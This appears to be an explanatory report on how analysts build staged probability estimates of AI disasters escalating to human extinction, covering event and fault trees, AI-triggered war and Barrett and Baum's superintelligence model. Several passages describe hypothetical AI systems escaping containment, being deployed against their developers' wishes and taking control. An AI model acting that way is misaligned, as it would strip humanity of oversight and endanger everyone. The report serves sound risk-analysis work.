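# Estimating how AI disasters could escalate to human extinction, stage by stage

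## What a staged estimate of extinction risk is

A staged estimate of extinction risk is a probability that an analyst works out in steps. The analyst describes a route by which humanity could die out, divides it into a sequence of events, estimates how likely each event is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. Analysts use this method because there is no past rate of human extinctions to project forward. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), people often apply it to disasters that would leave most of humanity alive but might set off something worse, such as an AI-enabled attack that draws nuclear-armed states into a war.

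### Direct and indirect risk

AI poses a direct risk of extinction if an AI system could itself kill everyone, and an indirect risk if an AI disaster could set off another event that does. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. First, people could use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI could help a military crisis escalate. Second, AI could speed up sciences such as biology faster than governments can respond. Third, developers could build a system with superhuman planning abilities and then lose control of it. The review ties this third route most directly to extinction.

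The war route is indirect and requires much less capable AI, because the weapons that would do the killing already exist. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made an early case for indirect risk, describing how AI systems of that time or the next few years could increase the risk from dangers researchers had already identified.

But an indirect route is harder to argue for, because it has more steps to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws one possible route as a series of arrows from a hazard to its effects, their spread, the failure to stop them, a civilization-scale catastrophe and finally a failure to recover. The paper holds that each arrow needs its own argument. Proof that AI could help attackers black out a country would support an early arrow but not the later ones.

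A single path to extinction can also involve both direct and indirect risk. A government that is losing a war might deploy an AI system it cannot control, and that system might then kill everyone. The disaster that started the war would be an indirect cause of extinction, even though the AI system killed people directly.

### Global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the term has no "single crisp definition". Forecasters need a clear threshold, and a common one is the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. World War II would not count, because it killed about 3% of the world's population, according to *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

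Extinction is the death of all humans, though some forecasting questions count humanity as extinct once only a few thousand people remain. Forecasters consider extinction much less likely than a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction.

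An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines it in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord gave the Los Angeles Review of Books two examples in which people survive: a ruined world whose inhabitants remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under totalitarian rule. Greaves (2023) adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction will come eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so it can be a catastrophe only by coming too early.

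The terms "existential" and "extinction" are easily confused. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that they may use them interchangeably, and they report one of Ord's figures for AI as a likelihood of extinction. Ord's figure also covers futures in which people survive without control of their fate, so anyone who used it for the last stage of an extinction estimate would get a number that is too high.

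Greaves raises another problem, which also affects indirect risk, with defining an existential catastrophe as any event that brings about the loss of most of the future's value. Under that definition, helping a stranger across the road is an existential catastrophe if it leads, through a century of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship. One solution is to count only the consequences that someone could reasonably have predicted, which leads Greaves toward a definition in terms of expected value. Staged estimates depend on a similar restriction, because multiplying probabilities along a path from an AI attack through war to extinction makes sense only if an analyst can foresee how the attack would change the odds of war.

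### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance of a flooded street on a random day is small; given a burst water main, it is large. To find the probability that several events all happen, one multiplies conditional probabilities by the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

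The rule is exact, so any error in a staged estimate comes from the numbers people put into it or from their choice of events.

Ord's figure for AI is itself the product of estimates for two stages. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

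The word "given" matters here because the first disaster can change the chance of the second. Ord told the same interviewers that he had trouble taking "double catastrophes" seriously, because two events with a chance of one in 100 each have a chance of one in 10,000 together. That calculation assumes that the events are unrelated. If the first disaster raises the chance of the second to one in 10, the chance of both is one in 1,000, ten times as high. Ord granted the point, and said that such arguments need a correlation of this kind to work. Claims of indirect AI risk assert that this correlation exists.

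The following example, including its four numbers, is invented. A great power war here means direct war between the strongest states, such as the United States, China and Russia.

| Stage | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Major AI-enabled attack within ten years | 10% | 10% |
| Great power war, given the attack | 5% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear exchange, given the attack and the war | 20% | 0.1% |
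| Extinction, given all of the above | 2% | 0.002% |

The total is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The 5% in the second row is the chance of war given that the attack has already happened, governments are angry and forces are on alert. An analyst would be wrong to use the ordinary chance of a great power war there.

People can easily lose track of what a product of probabilities is conditional on. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, estimate how a smaller war might grow into a great power war. They multiply the rate of smaller wars, the rate at which great powers join in on opposing sides, the rate at which this escalates, and the share of escalations that nobody manages to calm. They label the result as the probability of great power war given a smaller war. Strictly, that label fits only the product of the last three factors. Including the first gives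 the chance that a smaller war breaks out and then grows. In the invented example, including the first factor gives 0.002%, and leaving it out gives 0.02%, the chance of extinction by this path once the attack has taken place.

### From the path to the attack's contribution

The 0.002% is the probability that all four events happen. It is not the amount the attack adds to the risk of extinction, because the great powers could also go to war without it. Suppose they have a 3% chance of going to war over the same period if no attack occurs. The attack then raises the chance of war by two percentage points, from 3% to 5%. If the probabilities of the later stages stay the same, the attack adds 10% × 2% × 20% × 2%, or 0.0008%, by this path. More than half of the 0.002% is therefore risk that people would have faced without the attack.

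The product can also miss things. An attack might lead to extinction without a nuclear war, for instance by pushing governments to rush out AI systems that they have not made safe. A formula for the whole contribution has to cover every route:

Contribution = P(attack) × [P(extinction given attack) − P(extinction given no attack)]

In another invented example, the attack has a 10% chance of happening, and the chance of extinction from all causes is 1.2% if it happens and 1.0% if it doesn't. The attack therefore contributes 10% × (1.2% − 1.0%), or 0.02 percentage points, to the overall risk. This is the difference between the overall risk of 1.02% (10% × 1.2% + 90% × 1.0%) and the 1.00% risk if the attack were impossible.

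The attack may not cause the whole difference between 1.2% and 1.0%, because worlds with the attack may also differ from worlds without it in other ways. For example, high tension between states could make both the attack and a war more likely, and part of the difference would then come from the tension. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord makes a similar distinction for climate change. Cuts in emissions lowered the risk, while better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon only revealed that the risk was lower than people had feared. An AI attack would both cause harm and reveal that safeguards were weaker than people had assumed. An estimate of what preventing the attack would achieve should include only the part of the difference that the attack causes, which means comparing two imagined worlds that are alike except for the attack and its consequences.

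### Ord's existential risk factors

Ord uses this kind of comparison in *The Precipice*. He defines an existential risk factor as something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe but need not cause it directly. One can divide the total risk by direct cause, such as asteroids or engineered pandemics. One can also ask how much lower the total would be if any particular condition of the world were absent.

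Ord's main example is great power war. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He then asked his interviewers to imagine a button that removes all chance of war between the great powers, and guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of the total risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of one in six is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. He therefore said that great power war adds more than one percentage point of risk, which is more than he assigns to all natural risks combined.

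The tenth is a judgment, and the one in six draws on further judgments about particular dangers, so neither comes from a statistical model. Ord warns that his estimates for those dangers show only the right order of magnitude and could each easily be three times too high or too low. The same margin would put the figure for war between about 0.6 and 5 percentage points. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. The post also notes that Ord gives one in ten to "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose aims conflict with ours, without making clear whether this includes AI that upsets the nuclear balance as a side effect. If it does, an analyst who adds an estimate for AI-triggered war to Ord's total counts some of the risk twice.

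The button also removes the fear of war, which leads states to build weapons and cooperate less even if no war comes. Ord counts these effects as part of the factor. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that a war seriously damages the long-term future this century at 0.05% to 2%. This range leaves out the effect of conflict on other dangers, such as the careless release of an AI system, which Ord wanted to include, so it is less comparable to his estimate than it looks.

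Contributions of this kind need not add up to the total risk. If a catastrophe has a probability of 1% and requires both a war and a runaway AI system, preventing either one would remove the whole 1%. Each factor therefore contributes 1%, although the total is also 1%. Ord thinks there is a danger in the concept too, because almost any social problem affects existential risk in some way, and people may use that to justify continuing work they already liked. Having to give a number at least makes them state how much the problem contributes.

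### The dispute over the products

Analysts disagree about whether such numbers deserve any trust, and they do so from two directions.

Some think that multiplying the stages together gives totals that are far too small. Each extra stage multiplies the total by a number below one, so estimates that are a little too low at every stage produce a total that is much too low. If all four numbers in the invented example were half what they should be, the total would be a sixteenth of the right answer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Separate paths can also reinforce one another, and Kempkey and colleagues concede that treating theirs as independent understates the combined effect. They add that causes shared between paths, such as the spread of AI capabilities, may get counted more than once, which would overstate it.

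Others object that the arithmetic makes guesses look more reliable than they are. Kempkey and colleagues themselves decline to multiply probabilities for loss of control, saying the result would give only "false precision", and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probability of extinction. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, call quantifying such risks speculative.

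The probabilities used in a staged estimate can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages made the estimates about a million times lower. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute wrote that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested them. Debate doesn't reliably bring estimates closer together either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters spent four months of the tournament trying to persuade each other, with rewards for doing it well, and that neither side moved the other much.

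Both complaints can be true of the same estimate. The 0.002% in the example could be many times too low and also more precise than its author's knowledge justifies.

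## Defining the end point and laying out the paths

### Choosing an end point and a time span

Analysts have to choose the end point before the stages, because the end point determines which events to include. BSEE (2017), a risk assessment guide from the US regulator of offshore drilling safety, follows this order. A model of deaths on a rig, for example, has to cover different accidents from a model of pollution. For AI, the main possible end points are extinction, a collapse of civilization without recovery, and permanent loss of human control.

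Extinction is the easiest of these to define. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose it because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that it matters. The choice leaves out futures in which people survive in bad conditions. Some cases also remain doubtful. Critch and Krueger don't settle whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds were running, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct.

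The other two end points are harder to test, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. Survivors who have not rebuilt by 2150 might still do so by 2300. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want analysts who find no recovery by some date to report only that, and to argue separately for any claim that recovery has become impossible.

An outcome that one analyst treats as the end point may be an intermediate stage for another. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent loss of human control as an existential outcome, even if people stay prosperous. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) assume for their model that an AI able to dominate the world is not in itself a catastrophe. A future in which AI rules permanently and people live well would count towards the total risk under the first definition but not the second.

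The time span can matter just as much. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) defines its probability of extinction over a set period, such as the years to 2100. But some routes it describes take much longer. A war could destroy civilization, and the survivors could die out hundreds or thousands of years later in a disaster that an advanced society would have avoided. With a deadline of 2100, this path adds nothing to the estimate, even if the war made extinction certain. An analyst who wants to include it needs a later deadline or a different end point.

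Each stage also needs its own deadline. If an attack and the war it starts share one ten-year deadline, an attack at the end of the ninth year leaves only one year for the war to begin. Requiring the war to begin within two years of the attack allows the same time in every case, though the whole path may then run past ten years.

### Writing a test for each stage

Suppose two analysts estimate the chance that a clash between US and Chinese forces "escalates". The first takes this to mean any further exchange of fire and answers 40%. The second takes it to mean a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths and answers 10%. They may not disagree, since both could believe that there is a 40% chance of a further exchange of fire and that a quarter of such exchanges would grow into a war of that size.

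The most serious error comes when someone combines the two analysts' answers. Suppose both think that a war of that size would go nuclear 20% of the time, and that a smaller clash never would. The chance of nuclear use is then 10% × 20%, or 2%. Multiplying the first analyst's 40% by the second's 20% gives 8%, which is four times too high, even though each number is right for the event that analyst had in mind.

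A better stage would read: "Within 12 months of the first clash, fighting between US and Chinese forces kills at least 1,000 military personnel." The threshold is arbitrary, and a war with 900 deaths could be nearly as dangerous. But if two people give this stage different probabilities, they disagree about what is likely to happen rather than about what the stage means.

Stages involving AI need the same care. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as "prepotent" if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. They count it as deployment both when people release such a system and when a system already in use becomes prepotent. They apply the same rule to AI that humanity cannot survive. In one of their cases, people deploy a system they can live with, but a war then destroys the resources or cooperation that had kept them safe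 from it, making the system unsurvivable even though it has not changed. An analyst who counted only new releases would miss this path from war to extinction.

### Event trees, fault trees and influence diagrams

The invented example from the previous section is a chain in which an AI-enabled attack leads to a great power war, then a nuclear exchange, then extinction. A chain follows only one outcome at each stage, so this one leaves out what might happen if the attack did not lead to war, or if the war stayed conventional.

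An event tree keeps those other outcomes. It starts from one event and branches forward through what may follow. According to the University of Idaho's *Event trees*, it works best for accidents with several safeguards in place. In the example, the tree splits after the attack into war and no war, and the war branch splits again. The chances below come from the earlier example, except for the first two chances of extinction, which are newly invented to represent the possibility that frightened or losing governments deploy AI they cannot control.

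| Branch after the attack | Chance of the branch | Extinction, given the branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No great power war | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| War without a nuclear exchange | 4% | 1% | 0.04% |
| War with a nuclear exchange | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |

The products add up to 0.155%, and the chain includes only the last row, which is about an eighth of that. With other numbers, the last row could account for most of the total. An analyst who draws the tree also considers the first two rows, which the chain leaves out.

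This event tree leaves out any nuclear war that begins without the attack, and it treats a short naval war and a world war as the same event. Adding detail quickly makes an event tree unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no events in a row can produce 1,024 branches.

A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts from the final failure, which engineers call the top event, and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Logic gates join the events. Under an AND gate, all the lower events must happen for the upper one to happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The chain rule gives the probability at an AND gate. At an OR gate with two events A and B below it, the probability is:

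P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

In the example, the top event could be extinction after a nuclear exchange. An AND gate below it requires both that the exchange happens and that the survivors die out. The exchange has an OR gate beneath it, because a war could go nuclear or a false alarm could trigger a launch. The war has another OR gate, with the AI-enabled attack as only one of its possible causes. The fault tree therefore includes the wars that the event tree missed, but it leaves out every outcome other than its top event, such as a collapse that people survive.

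NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. It also describes the tree as a qualitative model that people can add numbers to afterwards. At an AND gate, people often multiply P(A) by the overall probability of B, when they should use the probability of B given A. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves of similar design in the same environment, which are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest.

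An influence diagram uses arrows to show which things affect which others. It can include decisions as well as chance events. In the example, an analyst might draw arrows from "tension between the powers" to both the attack and the war, and another arrow to the war from a decision to set up a crisis hotline. Unlike the chain, the diagram shows the shared cause. An arrow shows only that the hotline affects the chance of war, so the analyst still has to estimate by how much.

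Analysts can also combine these methods. BSEE describes a "bowtie" diagram, with a hazardous condition in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If great power war were in the middle, the left side would work like a fault tree and the right side like an event tree.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum applied these methods to a single path, in which people build an AI that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence, much more intelligent than humans in every respect. The AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

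The top of their tree is an AND gate, which requires both that the superintelligence gains the advantage and that its actions are unsafe. Each of these requires three conditions. The AI gains the advantage if superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds the first self-improving system, and containment fails. Its actions are unsafe if human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

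Lower down, OR gates group the different ways to meet a condition. For instance, the first system might have a new design or copy a whole human brain. Barrett and Baum add an "other" box at many points for ways nobody has listed. These boxes keep the logic complete, but analysts have little basis for estimating the probability of each one.

At two points, Barrett and Baum do not know which gate to draw and write "AND/OR?" instead. One gate joins safety measures developers build in before launch with those they take while the AI is improving itself. If either set is enough to make the AI's goals safe, both must fail for the AI to be unsafe, and the gate is an AND. If safety requires both sets, one failure is enough, and the gate is an OR. Suppose each set independently has a 30% chance of failing. The chance that the AI is unsafe is then 9% with an AND gate and 51% with an OR gate. Barrett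 and Baum suggest that analysts could assign a probability to each version. Someone who thought the two equally likely would get 30%.

They also describe one gate in two incompatible ways. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the superintelligence fails, but then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent "and" escaping containment. The second version fits their definition of containment better, because under that definition any measure that keeps the AI from gaining the advantage is enough.

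Barrett and Baum treat every event in the model as either true or false and assign no probabilities, because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The model also includes five interventions: boards that review risky projects, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AI systems, and the use of some AI systems to restrain others. Each is a decision with arrows to particular events near the bottom of the tree. The arrows are separate because the same intervention may work better at one point in the tree than another. For example, a review board might stop a large dedicated project but have little effect on an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

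The model leaves out an AI-triggered nuclear war and an AI that takes control without first improving itself, so it cannot serve as an estimate of AI risk as a whole. Critch and Krueger tried to make their list of cases complete by asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. They first separate out the cases where no single team was mainly responsible for the AI. For the rest, they ask whether the team failed to see that the AI would be unstoppable, whether it failed to see that the AI would be deadly, and whether the AI was deployed against the team's wishes. If all three answers are no, the team deployed a deadly AI on purpose. Every deployment of AI that humanity cannot survive therefore falls into exactly one class. They do not claim the same completeness for the social conditions that make such deployments more likely, such as races between developers.

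### Paths with and without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki cover more kinds of path in less detail. They allow paths to skip steps in their sequence from hazard to failed recovery, which the previous section outlined. Some stages can happen at once, a path can start partway along, and humanity can reach the end point during the catastrophe instead of afterwards.

For the last part of the sequence they define Q_cat, the probability of avoiding every existential end point given that the catastrophe has happened. To avoid them all, people must survive, keep or regain a viable civilization, and keep or regain influence over their future. The total risk is then:

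P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

The last term covers paths such as people gradually and irreversibly handing decisions over to AI. A chain that begins with a disaster leaves this term out, and the omission matters most when the end point includes permanent loss of control. Suppose the catastrophe has a 2% chance, Q_cat is 90%, and the last term is 0.5%. The total is then 0.2% (10% of 2%) plus 0.5%, or 0.7%, and most of it comes from paths without a catastrophe.

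Q_cat can also mislead when people use it alone to judge a policy. Suppose a policy prevents half of these catastrophes, and humanity would have recovered from all the ones it prevents. The chance of catastrophe falls to 1%. Q_cat falls from 90% to 80%, which makes recovery look less likely, but the existential risk from catastrophes is still 0.2%.

Analysts cannot generally find Q_cat by multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the three end points. If each chance is 90%, the product is about 73%. But the true figure could be as high as 90%, if the same disasters lead to all three end points, or as low as 70%, if no disaster leads to more than one.

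Sienicki and Sienicki also reject a universal formula that multiplies an AI system's capability, autonomy, access and other properties. Such a formula would make the whole risk zero if any property scored zero. Yet a person could use an AI with no autonomy to do great harm, and a single action could have lasting effects even if the system stopped running afterwards. This objection does not apply to the chain rule, which their own formula uses. They give no total because they have no calibrated way to turn descriptions of paths into probabilities.

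### Three barriers to extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a simpler division that fits any threat. A disaster has to start, spread worldwide and then kill the last survivors. People can stop it at each point, through prevention, response or resilience. The probability of extinction from a given threat is:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Both g and e are conditional on the steps before them. In the invented chain, c is the 10% chance of the attack, g is the 1% chance (5% × 20%) of both the war and the nuclear exchange, and e is 2%. The product is again 0.002%.

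For each step, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask why the barrier would fail. In one example, a proxy war escalates to nuclear war and causes an irreversible collapse. The catastrophe starts as a conflict, spreads because a few people can launch enormously powerful weapons, and causes extinction by removing abilities that survivors would need. If a false alarm starts the nuclear war and a nuclear winter follows, the explanation for the spread stays the same, but the origin is an accident and people die out because they can no longer grow food.

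The scheme also helps compare interventions, because halving any of the three factors halves p. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 100% and hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

They acknowledge that their calculation ignores interactions between barriers and between threats. For instance, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. They also warn that one catastrophe can weaken defences against the next, and compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where congestion prevented crews from using separate taxi routes, and two planes collided on the runway. An AI-enabled attack could similarly weaken defences against an unrelated pandemic, and the product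 for the attack and the war would not include that harm.

### A checklist for a well-formed stage

- **Event:** Could two people who disagree about the probability still agree afterwards on whether the event had happened? If not, add actors, a threshold and a source for the facts.
- **Deadline:** Does the stage have its own time limit, and does the whole path fit within the period of the estimate?
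- **Condition:** Does the question to the estimator list every earlier event?
- **Size:** Is the stage narrow enough for someone to estimate from evidence? BSEE also asks whether analysts have split events far enough to treat them as independent. Where they cannot, as with an attack and the war it provokes, they need a conditional probability.
- **Other branch:** What happens if the answer is no? If extinction could still follow, that branch needs an estimate too.
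- **End point:** If every stage happens, has the end point happened by definition? If people could still survive or recover, a stage is missing.

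## Estimating the links between AI, war and loss of control

Two stages are particularly hard to estimate, even when they are defined precisely: the step from an AI disaster to a great power war, and the step from such a war to an AI system that people cannot control. Neither has ever happened, so the limited evidence consists of proposed mechanisms, wars and crises with other causes, simulations, and a few minor incidents from 2026.

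### How AI could lead to war

An AI-enabled attack could start a war if the victim blames the wrong state. Suppose criminals use AI to black out part of Japan during a standoff over Taiwan. Investigators might need weeks to trace the attack, while ministers feel they have to respond within days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how a government that is unsure who attacked it must weigh the danger of escalating against the danger of doing nothing. A malfunction could cause the same confusion. If a faulty AI warning leads one state to move its forces, a rival sees only the movement and may take it for a threat.

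AI could also leave leaders less time to sort out such mistakes. It speeds up the detection and analysis of threats, and the Federation of American Scientists expects officials to feel pressure to act just as quickly. Staff who are short of time tend to accept a computer's output without checking it. Leaders may also worry that waiting for confirmation will make them look weak or lose them the chance to strike first.

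Nuclear-armed states deter one another partly because each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI could weaken this deterrence by finding an opponent's submarines and missiles, or by steering autonomous weapons against its command centres. A state that feared this might prepare to launch on an ambiguous warning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat such attacks, but reply that even unjustified fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

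A state might also go to war to stop a rival from building a very powerful AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. If leaders believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack before a rival builds it.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss the threat as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and the two leading AI states both have nuclear weapons. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

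*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the US research organisation RAND, adds practical objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious moment to attack.

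These mechanisms do not all belong in the same stage. Mistaken blame can only follow an AI disaster. A preventive attack is a response to a rival's success, so it belongs on the branch of the event tree where no AI-enabled attack has happened. In the report's first invented example, the chance of war was 5% with an AI-enabled attack and 3% without one. Suppose fear of a rival's AI adds one percentage point to each, making them 6% and 4%. The AI-enabled attack still adds only two points, although AI as a whole now accounts for more of the risk. Raising only the 5% would wrongly attribute the added risk to the attack.

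### Why AI might not lead to war

Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, set out the opposing case in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They consider these routes:

- AI makes one state stronger, and its leaders see an opportunity for aggression.
- A state attacks because it expects a rival to pull ahead.
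- AI makes war cheaper in lives and money.
- AI causes unrest at home, and leaders deflect the anger onto a foreign enemy.
- Military AI starts or worsens a crisis by accident.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very aggressive advice.

The four researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures add protection.

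Someone could accept this conclusion and still worry. They might think an AI-enabled attack would raise the chance of war from 3% to 5%, which would still leave war unlikely. The disagreement is over how well existing restraints would hold. The RAND researchers rely partly on human oversight and crisis management, but the Federation of American Scientists expects faster military systems to weaken both. Anyone who estimates that the increase is close to zero should be able to explain why officials would still have time to check a warning before acting on it.

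AI might make war less likely. In Perry World House and RAND's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could add stability, while other contributors see the race itself as the danger. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the effect may change as people gain experience with AI, so an estimate that is right for the next five years could be wrong for the 20 after that.

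### How a smaller war could grow

An AI disaster might also draw in the great powers through a smaller war. For example, an AI-assisted terrorist attack could set off fighting between India and Pakistan. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the two countries now have opposing great power backers, the United States and China, which was not the case during the Cold War.

They set out to test a common assumption, that smaller wars matter far less than great power wars as a source of catastrophic risk. They conclude that the evidence supports it poorly, but they do not estimate how the two compare. For the growth of smaller wars into great power wars they offer two models. Model A is the product described in the first section, which follows a single conflict:

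P(great power war) = rate of smaller wars × great power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

Great powers count as involved even if they only send weapons or advisers to opposing sides. Escalation means this involvement pushes them towards direct confrontation.

In Model B, they treat smaller wars as a background condition that strains relations between the great powers:

P(great power war) = instability effect × baseline rate of great power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

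An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars do not change the risk of war between the great powers. If the great powers have two crises a decade and 2% of crises lead to war, that risk is about 4% a decade. An instability effect of 1.5 would raise it to about 6%. In this model, many small wars could raise the risk even if none of them was likely to grow.

The table gives the main evidence Kempkey and colleagues cite for each factor and how they expect that factor to change as AI advances.

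| Factor | Evidence | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of smaller wars | 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946 | Somewhat likely to rise |
| Great power involvement | Allies acted on 23–30% of treaty obligations of all kinds, but on about 75% of specific military commitments | Likely to rise |
| Escalation | In 58 cases where a great power had promised to defend an ally, the promise failed to stop the opponent from escalating 41.4% of the time | Likely to rise |
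| De-escalation | Dozens of Cold War proxy wars, none of which led to a US–Soviet war | Somewhat likely to weaken |
| Instability effect | Changing alliances in the Sahel and the South Caucasus, and the testing of AI weapons in Ukraine | Likely to rise through politics, somewhat likely through an arms race |

An analyst cannot put these historical figures straight into the formulas. The 41.4%, for example, is how often opponents escalated despite a great power's promise, not how often two great powers then fought each other. Averages can also mislead, because about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars. Kempkey and colleagues therefore recommend looking at particular pairs or small groups of countries, such as China and the Philippines. A clash at sea between those two could bring in the United States through a defence treaty.

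No Cold War proxy war became a war between the superpowers, but that doesn't show that the risk was zero. Suppose there were 40 proxy wars. If each had a 7% chance of becoming a great power war, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none did. The count also depends on how "great power" is defined. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, but Kempkey and colleagues do not count this as a case of escalation because it never became a war between the superpowers. Anyone who regards China as a great power in 1950 would count one case in 40 instead of none.

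Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger during the Cold War was high and that people managed it well, if sometimes only barely. They credit direct lines of communication, hours to make decisions, shared nuclear red lines, and patrons' loose control over their proxies, which kept local fighting at some distance from the superpowers. AI could weaken these restraints. An autonomous weapon in a proxy war might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and fake videos could make it harder for leaders to trust each other in a crisis.

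But proxies can also prevent escalation. Between 2014 and 2022, Russia used them in eastern Ukraine to pursue its aims without a direct clash with other powers, and the conflict escalated most sharply when Russia abandoned that approach and invaded. If AI makes proxies cheaper and easier to disown, great powers may get involved in more wars while each involvement becomes less likely to escalate. An analyst who raises both the estimated number of involvements and the chance that each escalates because of AI needs a separate reason for each change.

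Model B's baseline crisis rate is difficult to estimate from historical records. Kempkey and colleagues define it as the rate without any effect from smaller wars, but smaller wars were going on throughout the period the records cover. A rate calculated from those records already includes the wars' effect, so multiplying it by the instability effect would count that effect twice. One way to avoid this is to set the instability effect to 1 at the historical average and estimate only how far AI moves the great powers away from that average.

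Kempkey and colleagues think it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. In Ukraine, an AI system called Avengers picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade lessons from the battlefield. Kempkey and colleagues regard the effect on great power war as an open question. Cheap drones inflict extremely heavy losses on massed attacks with armoured vehicles, and weapons that favour the defender could make war less tempting.

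Smaller wars might also make the original AI-enabled attack more likely. For catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of attempts by the success rate and the severity. They think it highly likely that, as AI advances, skills brought home from war zones will raise the success rate, but they call greater severity only "a realistic possibility". So far, they have seen fighters pass on ordinary drone skills this way, but no AI capabilities. Their formula gives expected harm, so its result cannot be used as the probability of a stage. Ten attacks that kill 1,000 people each have the same expected death toll as a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million, but only the larger attack would be likely to start a great power war.

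### Why "likely" is not a number for the formula

Kempkey and colleagues warn that their verbal judgments express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. "Likely to rise" means that a factor will probably increase, whether by a tenth or tenfold.

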